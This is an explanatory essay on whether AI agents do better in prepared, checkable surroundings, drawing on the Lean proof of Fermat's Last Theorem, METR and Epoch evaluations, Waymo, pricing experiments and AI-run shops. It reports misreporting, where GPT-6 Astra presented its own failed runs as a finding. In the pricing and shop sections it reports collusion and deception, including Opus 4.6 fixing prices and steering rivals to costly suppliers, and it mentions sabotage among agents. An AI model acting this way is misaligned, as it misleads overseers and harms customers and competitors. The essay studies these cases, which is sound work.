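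In September, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes 11 days of largely autonomous work, 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Suppose an agent proves each of 29,500 theorems correctly 99 per cent of the time. Without a checker, the chance that it makes no mistakes is about 1 in 10¹²⁹. If a checker rejects every faulty proof and the agent can try again, it needs about 29,800 attempts in total. Lean rejects each faulty proof before anything else can depend on it, much as frequent corrections keep an unstable system on course. At least for work that a computer can check, this weakens the 2022 forecast that AI's advantage would be mostly short-term.

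Claude's early attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The researchers then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on, and each proof had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite one another's work.

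In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the earlier work. Each agent also had its own virtual machine with no internet access. When teams of 100 had shared one machine, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

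So people had removed many possible surprises before the agents began. The new team also used a newer model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the preparation.

Lean checks only whether a proof follows from its definitions, so people still have to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. A proof also doesn't require forecasting the outside world, because prime numbers don't change while someone is studying them. These results show that AI can carry out very long chains of work in prepared surroundings, but they provide little evidence about how far ahead it could forecast an economy.

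### Work without an automatic check

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and got one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

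In November, Epoch tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the length limit on their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The proof checker Lean would have rejected an invalid proof, but Epoch's test had no comparable checker to alert Astra to its mistake.

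The comparison with mathematics is not quite fair, because the Fermat agents could keep trying until a proof passed, while Epoch's models had one attempt. Training also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models may be better at mathematics partly because they were better trained for it, and not only because Lean catches their errors as they work.

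Epoch's tasks aren't chaotic, either. A designer who draws a cluttered chart has misjudged what readers need, and predicting events further ahead wouldn't fix that. The contrast with mathematics is therefore stronger evidence that clear goals and quick feedback help than that predictability itself does.

Fixed rules and quick feedback seem to help AI systems even when individual events are unpredictable. In the video game Slay the Spire, players draw cards at random and can't know their next hand, but the rules are fixed and the effect of each move is soon clear. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 per cent, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. The models could draw on nearly ten years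 of writing about the game, but GPT-6 Astra also won 35 per cent of runs at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026.

AI is also improving at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that the share of projects automated by the best agent had risen from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months. AI can therefore partly overcome the lack of an automatic check.

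### Longer tasks and messier ones

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This differs from a prediction horizon, because a model with a time horizon of a week may finish such a task in an afternoon and doesn't need to foresee anything a week ahead.

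The 2025 paper also scored tasks for "messiness". A task counted as messier if, for example, the surroundings changed during the work or a mistake could be irreversible. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

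The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

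METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers.

The gap looks larger inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the models' time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, according to Faisal. Estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours and six hours respectively, or 33 and 41 times as long.

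Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to explain a gap this large. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

But the ratio of 33 probably exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes is therefore close in difficulty to 30 minutes, and nine hours is only 18 times 30 minutes. The gap is still wide, and work inside a company may be harder for AI because much of what an employee knows about a project never appears in the instructions.

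### Driverless cars and a closed road

Driverless cars work in surroundings that people have partly prepared. Roads have lane markings, signs and traffic laws, and the driverless-taxi company Waymo maps streets in detail before offering rides on them. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

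On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

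Freeways have no pedestrian crossings or traffic lights, so they seem more predictable than city streets. The cars failed where people had temporarily changed the layout. Such failures can be dangerous without showing up in the injury figures, because they are rare and may not cause a crash.

California and Waymo avoided the problem by keeping the cars off freeways. They could also reshape the cars' surroundings, for example by requiring construction crews to enter every closure in a shared digital map before setting it up. The cars could then plan around closures hours ahead, but they would still need to recognise closures on the road because a crew might forget to report one.

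### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In all of these cases, people prepared the surroundings and AI worked in them. Pricing experiments provide some evidence that AI systems change their own surroundings, because each seller's prices affect what its rivals do.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simple learning programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what each had charged in the round before. They started by trying prices at random, kept track of which earned the most, and experimented less over time. They had no way to communicate and no instructions to cooperate.

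Calvano and colleagues measured the result with

Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ)

where π is a firm's average profit, πₙ its profit under ordinary competition and πₘ its profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means full monopoly. In the main version, each item cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, which earned each firm 0.22 per round, and the monopoly price was about 1.93, which earned 0.34. The programs typically reached a Δ of 70 to 90 per cent. At 85 per cent, each firm earned about 0.32.

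The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both gradually returned to the high price, usually within five to seven rounds. This quick punishment gave both programs an incentive not to cut prices. In the terms used for platforms, each program had some performative power over the other.

This resembles feedback control, because the programs corrected a disturbance and restored the earlier price. But it doesn't show that collusion made prices more predictable. Demand and costs never changed in the main experiment, so two competing firms could also have kept the same price forever, at 1.47. Collusion clearly raised prices, but they were steady largely because of how the researchers built the market. The programs also stopped changing their behavior partly because their designers made them experiment less and less.

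The programs also learned slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than 2,300 years if firms changed their prices once a day. The effect weakened with more competitors, as the average Δ fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

Language models reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market. In each round, an agent read the recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then set a new price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went, and the agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars.

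An agent could aim to avoid price wars because they are unprofitable or because they are hard to predict. The first reason is more likely, since the instructions were to maximise profit.

### Shops run by AI agents

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the first version, published in 2025, even the best models failed in some runs. Some agents treated the expected delivery date as proof that goods had arrived. They then tried to stock the machine with products that weren't there, although they could easily have checked the stock first.

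Later models did better. The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and starts each agent with $500. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete at the same location and can email one another. In this version, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good suppliers secret. Fixing prices made its competitors' prices easier to predict, but the supplier tactic left those competitors with worse information about the market. There were some signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation, and it might have acted differently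 in a real business.

Anthropic tested a similar agent with real customers. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. During the first phase, it lost money, sold some items below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

For the second phase, Anthropic's staff used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a system for tracking customers and stock. They also made it follow procedures. Claudius had tended to promise a low price and fast delivery as soon as someone asked for a new product. Now it had to look up costs and delivery times first. The prices it quoted were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes requiring the procedures as one of the most effective changes.

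After a second agent began acting as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive was less effective than it looks from these figures, since it still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

The shop largely stopped having money-losing weeks. Because the staff changed the models, tools and procedures together, nobody can say how much the procedures contributed. The procedures resemble the rules Heiner recommends for people who often misjudge situations, since they stop the agent from choosing before it has the information to choose well. But people designed the main procedures, so Project Vend is better evidence that AI benefits from prepared surroundings than that it prepares them.

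### Predictability as a means to profit

None of the pricing or shop experiments could show whether an agent seeks predictability for its own sake, because none let it choose predictability separately from profit. A better test might offer an agent two suppliers. One always charges £1.02 per item, and the other charges 80p or £1.20 with equal probability, so its average price is £1. An agent that only maximises average profit should choose the second supplier, so one that chooses the first is paying an average of 2p more per item for a steady price.

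Even that choice would be hard to interpret if a run of high prices could bankrupt the shop, since a profit-seeking agent would also pay to avoid that. The researchers would need to give the agent enough money to survive any likely run of bad luck.

A pricing agent that pursues profit will keep prices steady only while this is profitable, and may start a price war once it predicts that it can drive a rival out. An agent that pursued predictability itself might keep prices steady even at a loss. The surroundings of both agents could be equally predictable for a while, so an observer can't tell the two apart by looking at the market only while prices are steady.

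Simulated markets also leave out much of what makes real ones hard to control. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, customers follow a fixed formula and can't organise a boycott. High prices would attract new firms in many real industries, but the main experiments fix the number of competitors. No competition authority investigates the agents, although Opus 4.6's agreement with its rivals would be illegal in most countries if real firms made it. The simulations can show that agents learn to steady one another's behaviour under these conditions, but not that the arrangement would last if new firms entered, customers rebelled or a court intervened.

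The Fermat agents are perhaps the clearest example of AI systems making their own surroundings more predictable. In the 1,000-agent experiment, the researchers appointed one lead and 999 helpers but gave them little guidance on how to organise the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. An agent that looked up a claimed task could then expect another agent to be working on it.

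The agents did this to prove a theorem, so predictability was again a means to another goal. It also helped that people had provided the database and that the agents shared a goal and a clear chain of command. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and replies. They do worse as long-lived equals with separate goals, and experiments on groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.
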